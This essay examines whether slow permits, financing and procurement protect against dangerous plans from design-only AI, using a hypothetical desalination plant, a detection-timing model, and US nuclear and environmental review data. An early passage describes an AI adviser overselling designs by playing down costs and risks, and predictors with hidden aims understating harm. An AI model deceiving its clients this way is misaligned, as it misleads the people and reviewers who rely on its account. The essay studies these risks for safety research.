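# Permits, financing and procurement delays as a safeguard against dangerous AI-generated plans

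## Design-only AI and the steps from a plan to a finished project

A design-only AI is an AI system that produces designs or plans for people to carry out and takes no action in the world itself. If someone asks it to design a bridge or a water plant, it returns drawings, calculations and perhaps a budget, but it does not order steel, move money or run machinery. An AI agent, by contrast, pursues a goal by taking actions of its own.

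The argument for restricting an AI to design is that it can then cause harm only through people who act on its plans, and those people can refuse. A large physical project involves many people over several years. Permits, financing, procurement, construction and testing all slow the path from a finished plan to a working project. Most people see this implementation friction as a drawback, but with a design-only AI it might also be a safeguard, because if a dangerous plan takes years to carry out, somebody could notice the danger and stop in that time.

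### Where the idea comes from

The idea of design-only AI predates the name. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed the "Oracle AI", a system that can only answer questions, and concluded that even this is hard to control. According to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), oracles are attractive because they can influence the world only through their users.

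Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applied the idea to engineering, arguing that even a superintelligent system could talk with clients, search through candidate designs and propose things for people to build without any component that pursues open-ended goals in the world. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described "STEM AI", a model trained purely on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems. It would know little about people, so it would be much worse at deceiving them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and assigns probabilities to its explanations. It produces predictions more than blueprints, though the paper also describes how to turn those predictions into designs for experiments.

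The industry has mostly pursued agents instead of design-only AI. Bengio and colleagues offered Scientist AI as an alternative to the generalist agents that the leading companies were building, but even LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, now works on agentic extensions of it, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). In Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, people still choose among the plans, but specialised AI systems carry out the pieces, so fewer people are involved in the work. Design-only AI still suits big engineering projects, where decisions such as whether to build a power station are few and need to be made well. Hubinger, discussing a related proposal, pointed out that keeping a human in the loop is little burden when the user needs only a small number of high-quality decisions.

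### What the restriction removes, and what it leaves

Bengio and colleagues call the range of actions open to an AI its "affordances". They observe that a system confined to an isolated computer still has some affordances as long as it communicates with its operators. Drexler acknowledges that an oracle affects the world through what its clients do, so the line between oracle and agent can blur.

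Drexler's answer depends on what developers optimise the system for. Suppose they reward it for good results in the world. If *a* is the event that the client follows the advice, *V* is the value of the outcome, and a refusal is worth nothing, the system's expected reward is P(*a*) × E[*V* | *a*], the chance that the client accepts times the expected value of the outcome if they do. The system can raise this product by giving better advice, but also by playing down the costs and risks to raise P(*a*), and a very capable system might be very good at that. If developers reward only E[*V* | *a*], the system gains nothing by overselling, because the chance of acceptance no longer affects its reward. Drexler adds that competition may undermine this remedy, because the best-selling adviser may be the most seductive one. Overselling would also affect permit officers and lenders, because the documents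 they work from are based on the AI's own account of its design and will understate the risks if that account does.

Even a system with no hidden aims can miss a hazard. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many separate questions. The proof relies on such patterns being rare among possible predictors and on nothing in the training favouring them. But the paper does not cover human misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The guarantee also depends on what the training data support, so a perfectly honest predictor can miss a hazard if the data give no hint of it.

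Reviewers still have work to do even if the designers of AI systems solve the problem of hidden goals. Drexler makes a similar point about design work, arguing that human oversight is not enough to avoid enormous problems because a system that gives people what they think they want can still produce a bad outcome.

### A desalination plant

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a coastal city is short of water. Its water utility asks a design-only AI to design a desalination plant and gets a good design. Pumps force seawater through membranes that hold back the salt. The plant makes 400,000 cubic metres of drinking water a day at the promised price and draws about 60 megawatts of electricity.

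The flaw is in the control system. To protect the membranes, the controller shuts off the pumps within a fraction of a second whenever the supply voltage sags. It restarts them all together once the voltage recovers. This is harmless on nearly every day of the plant's life. Then one night, when few large generators are running nearby, a storm takes out one of the two transmission lines that feed the region. The voltage sags and the pumps shut off. The sudden loss of 60 megawatts of demand pushes the voltage up, so the controller restarts the pumps, which pulls the voltage down again. The swings grow until protective equipment disconnects lines and generators, and the region loses power.

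The example also stipulates that no single reviewer has the job of looking for this. Grid companies do study large new customers before connecting them, but a study covers only what the engineers think to model. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's power grid, found a similar gap for data centres. Its alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) reports that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for the risks of large computing loads. NERC urged them to collect information that would also expose the problem with the desalination plant, including how fast a facility's demand can rise and fall, the settings that would disconnect it, and the voltage and timing at which it would reconnect.

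The alert does not oblige anyone to act, and the plant would probably fall outside it anyway. NERC's draft definition of a computing load covers sites of at least 20 megawatts, connected at 60 kilovolts, with more than one megawatt of information technology. The plant is big enough, but its equipment is mostly pumps rather than information technology. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) would place a new category of registered entity, for large computing loads, under binding standards. This would help with data centres but seemingly do nothing about the plant. MRO, one of NERC's regional counterparts, says in its notice *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* that many planning assumptions developed around traditional industrial customers. The plant resembles such a customer on paper, so reviewers could easily assume they already understand it.

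### From the plan to the finished plant

Drexler's essay *The Platform* divides the work of putting an idea into use into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, which it says overlap. These are engineering stages, and a plant that needs a stretch of coast, borrowed money and a grid connection also needs several outside parties to agree. The usual steps for such a project are application, public approval, financing, procurement, construction and commissioning, though in practice several run at once and a refusal at one can send the design back to an earlier step.

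The utility's staff and their consultants, who are the people who most want the plant built, write the application. They have the whole design, which few people after them will see, and they divide it to fit the forms. The planning office gets a site plan, the environmental regulator gets figures on salty waste water, and the grid company gets a figure for peak demand. No form has a box for the controller's restart logic, so it stays in the utility's files.

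Public approval consists of several approvals, because each authority decides under its own law. Planners look at land use, noise and traffic. The environmental regulator looks at the seawater intake and the discharge, and the health authority checks whether the water is fit to drink. Residents can object, but only to what they find in the published documents. The grid company, often a private firm, decides separately on the connection. It sees the location, the voltage and the expected demand, treats the pumps as ordinary motors, and checks that its lines can carry the load.

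Lenders and investors want to know whether they will get their money back. Their technical advisers, who may well see more of the design than any official does, check how long the membranes will last, whether the output matches the water contract, and whether the cost estimate is believable. Insurers price the risk of damage to the plant and of claims against its owner. A regional blackout would mostly harm other people, so lenders consider it only to the extent that the owner would be liable.

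In procurement, the utility's buyers break the design into packages and invite bids. The pump maker learns the pressures and flows. The controls supplier gets the full restart logic and is the first outsider to read the dangerous instructions. But that supplier has no model of the regional grid, and the utility pays it for software that matches the specification, which this software does.

Once construction starts, builders and site inspectors check the work against the drawings. They are good at catching weak concrete, bad wiring and any departure from the design. But if the drawings contain a fault, the builders will reproduce it, and more exactly if they are careful.

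At commissioning, the owner, the contractors and the grid company switch the plant on and test it. This is their first chance to observe the plant itself instead of reading descriptions of it. For computing loads, NERC recommends tests at full load and at no load and, if possible, with the voltage raised and lowered ten per cent from normal while the equipment is running. Such a test would have a fair chance of showing the pumps dropping out and returning together, but the desalination team has no instruction to run one. It measures water quality, pressure and power use on an ordinary day with both transmission lines in service, and the plant passes.

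The controls supplier has the restart logic and the grid company has a model of the network, but in the ordinary course of the six steps nobody has both. An engineer who did, and who had a reason to compare them, could probably find the fault.

Drexler expected that people would have the time, and good reason, to consider what AI systems suggest on strategic questions, but he also allowed that a decision maker under pressure could scan a list of options and quickly choose one on instinct. The plant's reviewers have years, but in the example nobody asks about the grid in that time. Does the time these steps take protect anyone, and under what conditions?

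## When a delay protects: the argument and its arithmetic

The case for relying on slow projects to catch a dangerous plan rests on five premises:

1. Dangerous plans pass through slow steps.
2. Someone can see the danger while those steps are under way.
3. Whoever sees it can stop the project.
4. The steps will stay slow.
5. The protection is worth more than the waiting costs.

The argument needs all five. If a plan takes only a laptop or a workbench to carry out, it never reaches a permit office, however good that office is. If it does spend years in approvals, someone still has to look for the right thing. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* relies on how organisations already handle ambitious projects. Planners offer alternatives, decision-makers choose, and plans change when monitoring reveals problems, but the desalination example lacks that monitoring.

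People who see the danger may also be unable to stop it. Switching off the AI would not be enough, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, shutting down a system may not halt a process that other people have already acted on. This is the normal case with an AI that only produces designs. The utility, the lenders and the pump maker all have copies of the design by the time anyone worries about the plant, so somebody has to stop the people involved. *The Law of Stop* (2026) catalogues ways in which this goes wrong. Sometimes the person best placed to act lacks the necessary permissions. Sometimes a stop is available, and even mandatory, but nobody uses it, as when a pilot continues an unstable landing approach instead of going around.

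Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known optimists about the steps staying slow. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, holds that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between a new AI capability and its effect on society, which gives people many points at which to intervene. This is close to a general version of the friction argument, but they do not rest their whole case for safety on it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also from the Institute, they explain that slow diffusion supports their view of the labour market, while their view of misuse depends on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. That distinction seems right, because one particular plan can be carried out very fast even in an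 economy that adopts AI slowly on average.

Delays also have a downside even when they work, because most plans are presumably harmless and the city is short of water while it waits.

### Delay, review and deterrence

A slow approval process might make people safer through delay, review or deterrence. Delay is just time passing, review is someone examining the plan, and deterrence is people not submitting a bad plan because they expect a reviewer to catch it.

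Suppose the plant's application spends eleven months at the planning office, and an officer works on it for three weeks of that. All eleven months add to the lead time, but only three weeks are review time. The rest is queue time, which does nothing to expose the flaw.

*Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, teaches that delay is effective only after detection. A fence that takes an intruder ten minutes to cut gives the guards ten more minutes to arrive if an alarm has already sounded, but no extra time if no sensor covers the fence. The time a plan spends in a queue for permits, financing or procurement gives no protection for the same reason, because nobody is watching for danger while it waits.

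Deterrence is harder to assess, and the same slides describe it as impossible to measure. It depends on the prospect of detection, so a saboteur has little to fear from a five-year queue in which nobody reads the plans, though an impatient developer with a good project might give up. Deterrence also does nothing to prevent honest mistakes. The utility doesn't know that its controller is dangerous, so it has no reason to hold the application back.

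Queue time helps in one situation, when evidence arrives from elsewhere during the wait. Suppose another city built a plant from the same design two years earlier, and its pumps brought down the local grid during a storm. The first city's utility would hear about the failure while its own application was still pending.

How often this happens depends on how people learn about harm, and economists who study AI regulation disagree about that. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that can adopt a risky new technology sector by sector. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at random at a constant rate, however many sectors have adopted the technology. Each month without a disaster is therefore evidence that the technology is safe, and the best policy is to adopt slowly and speed up as confidence grows. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal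 Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption, so that harm can be discovered only through use and the chance of a warning equals the share of adoption. At zero adoption the planner learns nothing by waiting, so delay can be the wrong policy, especially if adoption is reversible.

A desalination plant could cause both kinds of harm. An engineer with the right documents could find the restart fault before construction starts, but the long-term effect of salty waste water on a particular bay might show up only after years of operation. With that kind of harm, cities that wait benefit by learning from what happens to the first city to build, and if every city waits, none of them learns about the effect.

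Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by waiting and learning by doing in one model. They proved that a regulator unsure of what a company knows gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast the technology may scale up and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. They add that slowness also leaves time to reduce the harm itself, for example by developing technical fixes or writing new rules. A national standard for restart settings, adopted while the plant waited, could make the plant safe even if nobody ever noticed that it had been dangerous. This benefit depends on somebody working on the standard during the wait.

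A regulator could also use a delay to learn about a product. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a trial in a restricted setting, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the product. A trial delays public release, as a queue would, but also gives the regulator more information.

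### The timing condition

For a delay to protect anyone, somebody has to find the danger and stop the project before the harm becomes unavoidable:

detection time + stopping time < lead time

The safety buffer is the lead time minus the time needed to find the fault and the time needed to stop the project. For the desalination plant, it is prudent to treat the lead time as ending on the first day of operation, since the storm could come on any night after that. Say this is 60 months after the AI delivers the design, and that stopping takes 12 months. If an engineer finds the restart fault in month 40, the buffer is 8 months, but if the engineer finds it in month 50, the buffer is minus 2 months and the plant starts up before the process of stopping it is finished.

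A programmer could probably fix the software fault in a week by rewriting the restart settings. The rest of the twelve months goes on convincing the utility of the finding, repeating the grid study and settling who pays.

*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) defines the critical detection point as the last place on an intruder's path where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond. For a project, the equivalent is the lead time minus the stopping time, which is month 48 for the plant. If reviewers discover a problem after that, they will be too late unless they can stop the project faster than expected.

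This is a problem for a voltage test at commissioning, which happens in the last few months, well past month 48. The test could still protect the grid if it were a hold point, meaning that the plant could not run until the grid company had approved the result. The project would then stop by default, and the stopping time would shrink to almost nothing. If the test is only a formality, stopping the project would still take the full twelve months.

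Aragon lists late detection, insufficient delay and slow response as separate ways a protection system can fail, and all three apply to projects. Adding delay is an expensive way to make up for the other two. If the grid company would have found the fault in a week but had nobody with the authority to act on it, giving somebody that authority would be better than adding a year to the permit process.

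Under guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), detection of an intruder begins when a sensor picks something up and ends when someone has assessed the cause. The chance of detection is therefore the chance of sensing multiplied by the chance of a correct assessment. The same applies to detecting a dangerous plan. If a junior engineer sends a worried email in month 30 and nobody competent reads it until month 49, the detection time is 49 months.

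### A simple model

In practice nobody knows the detection time in advance. A toy model, with invented numbers and no published source behind it, can show how the pieces fit together. It gives the probability *P* that people stop a dangerous plan in time:

*P* = *c* × (1 − exp(−*r* × (*T* − *S*)))

Here *c* is the coverage, *r* is the monthly detection rate, *T* is the lead time and *S* is the stopping time, both in months. When some reviewer is asked, and able, to look for a danger and the detection rate is constant, the chance that the danger is still hidden after *t* months is exp(−*rt*). A discovery is useful only if it comes before month *T* − *S*, so the chance of a useful discovery is 1 − exp(−*r*(*T* − *S*)). Multiplying this by *c* gives *P*, because dangers that nobody looks for go undiscovered. If *T* is no longer than *S*, there is no time to act and *P* is zero.

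A rate of 0.05 means roughly a 5 per cent chance of discovery each month, or an average of 20 months to discovery. Coverage of 0.8 means reviewers would look for eight out of ten dangerous flaws that a plant like this one might have.

| Case | *c* | *r* | *T* | *S* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year project | 0.8 | 0.05 | 60 | 12 | 0.73 |
| Two-year project | 0.8 | 0.05 | 24 | 12 | 0.36 |
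| Two-year project, faster detection | 0.8 | 0.5 | 24 | 12 | 0.80 |
| Five-year project, low coverage | 0.1 | 0.05 | 60 | 12 | 0.09 |
| Two-year project, faster stop | 0.8 | 0.05 | 24 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Ten-year project | 0.8 | 0.05 | 120 | 12 | 0.80 |

Shortening the project from five years to two cuts the protection by half. The lead time falls by 60 per cent, but the stopping time stays the same, so the time in which a discovery is still useful falls by 75 per cent, from 48 months to 12. To restore the protection to 0.73, reviewers would have to work four times as fast, at a rate of 0.2 a month. This is a reason for caution about reforms that shorten approvals by a modest-sounding percentage, because the loss of protection depends on the share of *T* − *S* that they remove.

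However, better review can more than make up for the loss. At a rate of 0.5 a month, the two-year project is safer than the original five-year one. The same reviewers could have both rates. Suppose they find dangers at a rate of 0.5 a month while examining the plan, but examine it only one month in ten. Their average rate over the whole project is then 0.05. In the 48 useful months of the five-year project, they review the plan for 4.8 months. If they worked on the two-year project without a break, they would review the plan for 12 months before the last useful moment. In the model, protection depends only on the months of review, not on the time spent in queues.

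Low coverage is a much worse problem, because more time cannot fix it. With *c* at 0.1, a century of review would not raise *P* above 0.1. Coverage of the restart fault is that low or lower. Even if the plant's reviewers are excellent at finding the eight flaws they know about, the city could still have a blackout.

Cutting a month from the stopping time raises *P* exactly as much as adding a month to the lead time, and it doesn't delay the city's water. If the utility could fix a fault within a month of hearing about it, *P* for the two-year project would rise from 0.36 to 0.55.

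Each extra month of delay also raises *P* by less than the one before. At a lead time of 24 months, one more month adds about 2.2 percentage points. At 60 months, it adds less than 0.4, and doubling the lead time to ten years adds only 7 points in all. The city, however, loses about as much from each month of waiting as from the one before. So the fifth year of delay might not be worthwhile even if the first two are.

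The model can also be used to judge how reassuring it is when no one reports a flaw. Suppose the city initially put the chance of a serious flaw at 10 per cent, and 48 months have passed without a report of one. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to about 3 per cent if coverage is 0.8, but only to about 9 per cent if coverage is 0.1. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a long quiet period should make people steadily more confident. This holds in their model because any coming disaster eventually happens and everyone sees it. But reviewers who are not looking for flaws will also report none, and a project team can easily mistake that for evidence that the plan is safe.

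### What the model leaves out

The most generous assumption is that a discovery always stops the project. If people acted on a discovery only half the time, the 0.73 probability for the five-year project would fall to about 0.36, the same effect as losing three years of lead time.

The constant detection rate is also generous. Some dangers are harder to find than others, and a flaw that has survived three years of review is probably one of the hard ones. Suppose half of the covered dangers have a detection rate of 0.09 a month and the other half 0.01. The average is still 0.05, but *P* for the five-year project falls from 0.73 to about 0.55, because reviewers find nearly all the easy dangers early and then make slow progress on the rest. The formula also rests on the assumption that longer review finds more dangers, which needs to be checked against evidence from practice.

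The model also counts time from the day the AI delivers its plan. This is reasonable for the restart fault, which is in the utility's files from the beginning. But if a danger becomes visible only in month 36, when the equipment arrives on site, the five-year project has 12 useful months left and gives no more protection than the two-year one. A harm that appears only in operation, the kind that concerns Gans, may leave no useful months.

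The formula also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer could reach a very high detection rate by objecting to everything, but people would eventually stop listening. The formula assumes that reviewers have only one plan to consider, but AI systems could send many plans to the same few people, which would lower the detection rate for each plan.

Finally, *c* and *r* describe dangerous plans, which may be harder to check than ordinary ones. If the AI oversells its designs, as Drexler warned it might, the riskiest ones could come with the most reassuring paperwork. Reviewers who are excellent at catching ordinary flaws could then still be poor at catching dangerous plans.

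### How nuclear inspectors and maintenance engineers set their timetables

IAEA inspectors do this sort of arithmetic when they check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. They start with the conversion time, which is the time it would take to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The 2022 edition of the IAEA safeguards glossary puts this at seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal. Pure compounds such as plutonium oxide would take one to three weeks. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months.

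The inspection timetable follows from these figures. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA set a goal of detecting a sudden diversion within one month for unirradiated material that a country could use directly in a weapon, three months for irradiated material of that kind, and one year for material that would first need further enrichment or irradiation. Inspectors could take longer in countries where they had already concluded that there was no undeclared material or activity. The 2022 edition describes performance targets tailored to each country. It also uses "detection time" for the time available to detect a step towards a weapon, which is closer to a project's lead time.

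Two features of this system would carry over well to AI-generated plans. First, the inspectors plan for a fast opponent, using conversion times based on a country that has already built the necessary facilities, tested the processes and made the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Anyone who relies on a project taking five years should ask how quickly a determined builder could finish it, since it could take less time than usual. Second, the inspectors plan for deceit. The glossary lists falsified records and dummy fuel assemblies among the tricks to expect, and an inspector can check for them by measuring the material, while a permit officer who has only the utility's forms has no such check.

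Even so, the system does not fully meet the timing condition. The one-month interval between inspections is longer than the 7 to 10 days needed for conversion, so a country that seized weapons-grade metal just after an inspection could have shaped it into parts before the next one. The agency leaves transport and final assembly out of the conversion time, which gives some slack. But matching detection time to conversion time leaves little or no allowance for stopping time, and diplomacy is slow. Part of the protection must therefore come from deterrence. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence essentially non-quantifiable and expects it to rise with the agency's ability to detect. Deterrence works on governments that fear exposure, but it would do nothing about a flaw that neither the AI nor the utility knows is there.

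Maintenance engineers deal with faults that aren't deliberate, which makes their problem closer to the desalination plant's. A worn bearing usually vibrates or runs hot for a while before it breaks. The "delay time" is the interval between when an inspection could first reveal a defect and when the defect causes a failure. The operations researcher A. H. Christer introduced the idea in 1976 for the upkeep of buildings, and *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems* (Christer and Waller, 1984) extended it to industrial plant. Engineers use it to space inspections so that at least one falls within the delay time of most defects.

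The length of the delay time depends on who is looking. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* gives the example of a car exhaust whose support bracket is rusting through. The driver never looks under the car and so gets virtually no warning, but a mechanic could have spotted the rust weeks or months earlier. If the bolts are working loose instead, the exhaust rattles, and the driver also gets days or weeks of warning. Similarly, an engineer with both the restart logic and a model of the grid would have years of warning about the desalination plant, while the planning office would have none.

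The arithmetic is simple when inspections are perfect. If defects appear at a rate λ, and *F*(*t*) is the share of them that cause a failure within time *t* of becoming visible, the expected number of failures between inspections a time τ apart is

λ × ∫₀^τ *F*(*t*) d*t*

In Wang's worked example, two defects appear each day, and their delay times vary randomly, with an average of slightly more than 30 days. The formula implies that about 10 per cent of defects would turn into failures with weekly inspections, and about 34 per cent with inspections every 30 days. Inspections every 30 days miss so many because many defects have delay times much shorter than the average. Similarly, a long average lead time is weak protection against dangerous AI-generated plans if those plans tend to be the quick ones.

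Real inspections also miss things. Wang reports that almost none of the case studies using the method supported the assumption of perfect inspection, and in the worked example each inspection has a 70 per cent chance of catching a given defect. An inspection and a failure each cause half an hour of downtime. With those figures, Wang finds that weekly inspection keeps total downtime lowest, so a typical defect is inspected several times before it causes a failure. Two inspections would catch 91 per cent of defects and three about 97 per cent, if misses are independent. If every inspector has the same blind spot, the extra inspections add nothing, and permit reviewers may well share one because they all work from the same application.

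A factory manager can choose the inspection interval, pays for the inspections and suffers the breakdowns, so has both the power and the motive to get the timing right. Nobody is in that position for the desalination plant. Its five years add up the time that planners, lenders, suppliers and builders each needed for their own purposes, and none of them asked how long it would take to find a fault in the restart logic.

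## How long government approvals take and what reviewers look for

Some of the people involved in the desalination plant's five years are officials whose job is to look for danger, though nobody set that timeline with the restart fault in mind. Their contribution depends on how long they have the plan, how much of that time they spend examining it, and what question they are legally required to answer. Nuclear licensing, environmental review and drug approval in the United States are good cases to examine because they are slow and unusually well documented. Reforms in 2025 and 2026 have started to shorten such approvals, and the durations given here predate them.

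### Nuclear licensing

A company needed approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both to build a reactor and to operate it. Every reactor operating in 2020 had been licensed in two steps, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. The company first got a construction permit, finished the design during construction, and then applied for an operating licence. In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, which authorised construction and, with conditions, operation. A reactor vendor could also ask the NRC to certify a standard design for 15 years without naming a site.

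Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff first checked that a reactor application was complete enough to review. They then compared it with the regulations, looking at earthquakes, weather and population around the site, the reactor's design, its expected response to hypothetical accidents, its radioactive discharges and the emergency plans. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group that advises the five commissioners, also reviewed the application. Other staff reviewed the environmental effects. The law required a public hearing before construction even if nobody objected.

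The reviewers had to decide whether the documents gave what the NRC calls "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. This question is broad for permit law, and a reviewer who thought of a new way for the reactor to release radiation would have been entitled to raise it. But the staff based their review of the standard design mainly on information from the applicant, which was the reactor's vendor.

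Outsiders could force a contested hearing, though getting one was hard. According to Finan (2025), in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*, a report for the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance, objectors had to raise at least one specific, relevant objection backed by facts or expert opinion, and show that the decision could affect them directly. They could not use the hearing to challenge an NRC regulation without a special waiver. If the utility was using a certified design, they also could not reopen anything the NRC had settled during certification.

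That last rule would matter a great deal for AI-generated designs. Suppose a vendor got one certified and twenty utilities then applied to build it. Certification would have been the main chance to catch a fault in the standard design, because the twenty licensing reviews would mostly not have re-examined it. The NRC kept the power to change a certified design if public safety required it, but its staff would have needed a reason to look again.

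The best-known combined licences are those for Vogtle 3 and 4, two AP1000 reactors in Georgia. The utility applied on 28 March 2008, according to the NRC, and the staff finished checking that the application was complete on 30 May, as an NRC schedule shows. On 26 August 2009 the agency authorised limited early work at the site. The commissioners eventually voted 4 to 1 in favour, and the NRC's *Issued Combined Licenses and Limited Work Authorizations for Vogtle* dates the licences to 10 February 2012. The whole process took three years and ten months. (Finan gets three and a half years by starting the count in August 2008.)

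Workers began preparing the foundations well before the licences arrived. Because licensing and construction overlapped, adding their durations would overstate the lead time.

The Vogtle period is also hard to divide into review and queue time. Finan blames much of the delay on the AP1000 design. The NRC had first certified it in January 2006, after 46 months, but the vendor amended it to meet new requirements on aircraft impact, and the agency did not finish reviewing the amendments until December 2011. Some of this was queue time for the Vogtle application, but it was also review, because engineers were examining the design that Vogtle was going to use. The V.C. Summer project in South Carolina, which used the same reactor, took four years for the same reason. Several other combined licences took six to nine years, but Finan attributes that largely to companies cutting back their investment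 when the market changed, which is clearly queue time.

The approval of NuScale's first small reactor divides more clearly into safety review and rulemaking. The company's application for certification was dated 31 December 2016, and the NRC announced on 30 March 2017 that it had accepted it for review, according to the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023). The staff completed their technical review in August 2020 and the commissioners voted to certify the design in July 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *US regulator completes first SMR design certification rulemaking*. The final rule came out on 19 January 2023. The process took six years, including about 41 months of technical review and then 29 months in which the agency turned a finished safety finding into a regulation. The public could comment on the draft rule, and a commenter might in principle have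 spotted a safety problem, but saying that the design had six years of safety review would overstate it by more than two years.

By the time the rule certifying its 50-megawatt module appeared, NuScale had raised the module's output to 77 megawatts and had just applied for approval of the new version. Building even the certified version still required a licence for each site.

For reactor applications more broadly, Finan reports that legal, management and advisory committee reviews sometimes took about a third of the schedule for the safety evaluation. I would treat that time as a mix of review and waiting in queues.

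The advisory committee gave the design a fresh review, while lawyers editing the wording of a report were unlikely to find a flaw such as a weak pipe. The mandatory hearing typically added another six months, according to an Idaho National Laboratory analysis that Finan cites, and a contested hearing could take a year or more.

The combined licence also listed inspections and tests, each with a criterion for passing. According to the NRC's *Pre-Operational ITAAC Hearing Process for New Reactors*, the reactor could not operate until the agency had found that it met every criterion. For Vogtle, the commissioners added a condition on inspecting and testing squib valves, which are part of the passive cooling system. The licence's tests produced new evidence about the reactor as built, but engineers had written the criteria years earlier from the design, so the tests mostly checked whether the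 builders had followed that design.

### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) applies to major actions by federal agencies, which include approving a private project on federal land and often include issuing it a permit. NEPA requires the agency to determine a project's significant effects, consider alternatives and publish the results. After meeting these requirements, the agency may still approve a harmful project. Finishing a review neither grants nor denies approval, because other laws govern the permits themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* (2026).

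The depth of the review depends on how much harm the agency expects. For routine actions, it can use a categorical exclusion, which requires little or no analysis. If it is unsure, it prepares an environmental assessment, which leads either to a finding of no significant impact or to a full study, called an environmental impact statement. About 99 per cent of reviews stop at one of the two lighter levels, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. The slow process starts only if an agency suspects a serious effect, so a plan with a hidden danger could pass through quickly if it looks harmless.

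There is no government-wide figure for how long environmental assessments take. At the Department of Transportation they averaged 9.6 months, but that average covers only assessments that both started and finished between 2021 and 2023, so it leaves out the slowest ones.

For a full impact statement, the agency announces its intent, asks the public what it should study, and publishes a draft. MacGregor, King and Kuehl (2024), in *Legislative hearing on H.R. 6129, H.J. Res. 168, and a Discussion Draft*, a memo by Republican committee staff in the House, give the minimum periods: 45 days for comments on the draft, and 30 days between the final statement and the decision. The council measured the time from the announcement to the final statement:

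| Year of final statement | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median duration in years | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Finished within two years | 24% | 30% | 39% | 41% | 33% | 41% |

The often-quoted longer figure of four and a half years is the mean from an earlier count by the Council on Environmental Quality (2020), which covered statements from 2010 to 2018 and measured time to the final decision. The median in that count was 3.5 years. A few very slow reviews pull the mean up. Of the 1,903 statements from 2010 to 2024, 15 took between 13 and 14 years. Fast reviews matter more to anyone relying on delay for safety, and agencies finished 542 of these statements, or 28 per cent, within two years.

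None of this shows how long anyone spent examining a project. The council did not adjust for pauses, because agencies had not consistently recorded them. *How Long Does It Take?*, from the Washington institute Resources for the Future, offers limited evidence. It covers 32 solar projects that completed impact statements between 2009 and 2023, and identifies the causes of delay in the 11 slow ones. In four, the developer had changed the technology or the company had changed hands. In another four, reviewers or tribes raised problems that led to a redesign. The agency's own process delayed the remaining three. So in about a third of the slow cases, the extra time was spent on something like finding and fixing a danger.

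The official measurement of review time also starts late. For 12 of the 21 solar projects with a known application date, more than two years passed between application and announcement. The researchers think part of that time probably went to work on environmental issues, which would be review time that the council's figures leave out.

The public comment period is the best chance for people outside the project to tell the agency something it doesn't know. At the legal minimum of 45 days, it makes up about 6 per cent of the median 2024 review.

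### What lawsuits add

Opponents can sue once the agency has decided, and before the reforms they generally had six years to do so. Judges reviewed whether the agency had taken a "hard look" at the consequences and followed the procedure, not whether the project was dangerous. If the agency had not done both, they sent the decision back and often cancelled the approval in the meantime.

Lawsuits over NEPA decisions were rare overall. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2019) found about one for every 450 decisions. Lawsuits were far more common for the big projects that need impact statements.

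The most quoted figure on delay is 4.2 years, from the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, which examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies won about 80 per cent of them. The figure is the average time from publication of the environmental review to the end of the appeal. MacGregor and colleagues told members of Congress that litigation over impact statements takes 4.2 years on average, but that figure includes time before anyone had sued, and the sample included challenges to shorter assessments and only cases that went to appeal. The legal scholar Eric Biber pointed out in Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* that cases that end in the trial court are usually quicker, so a sample of appeals overstates the typical delay.

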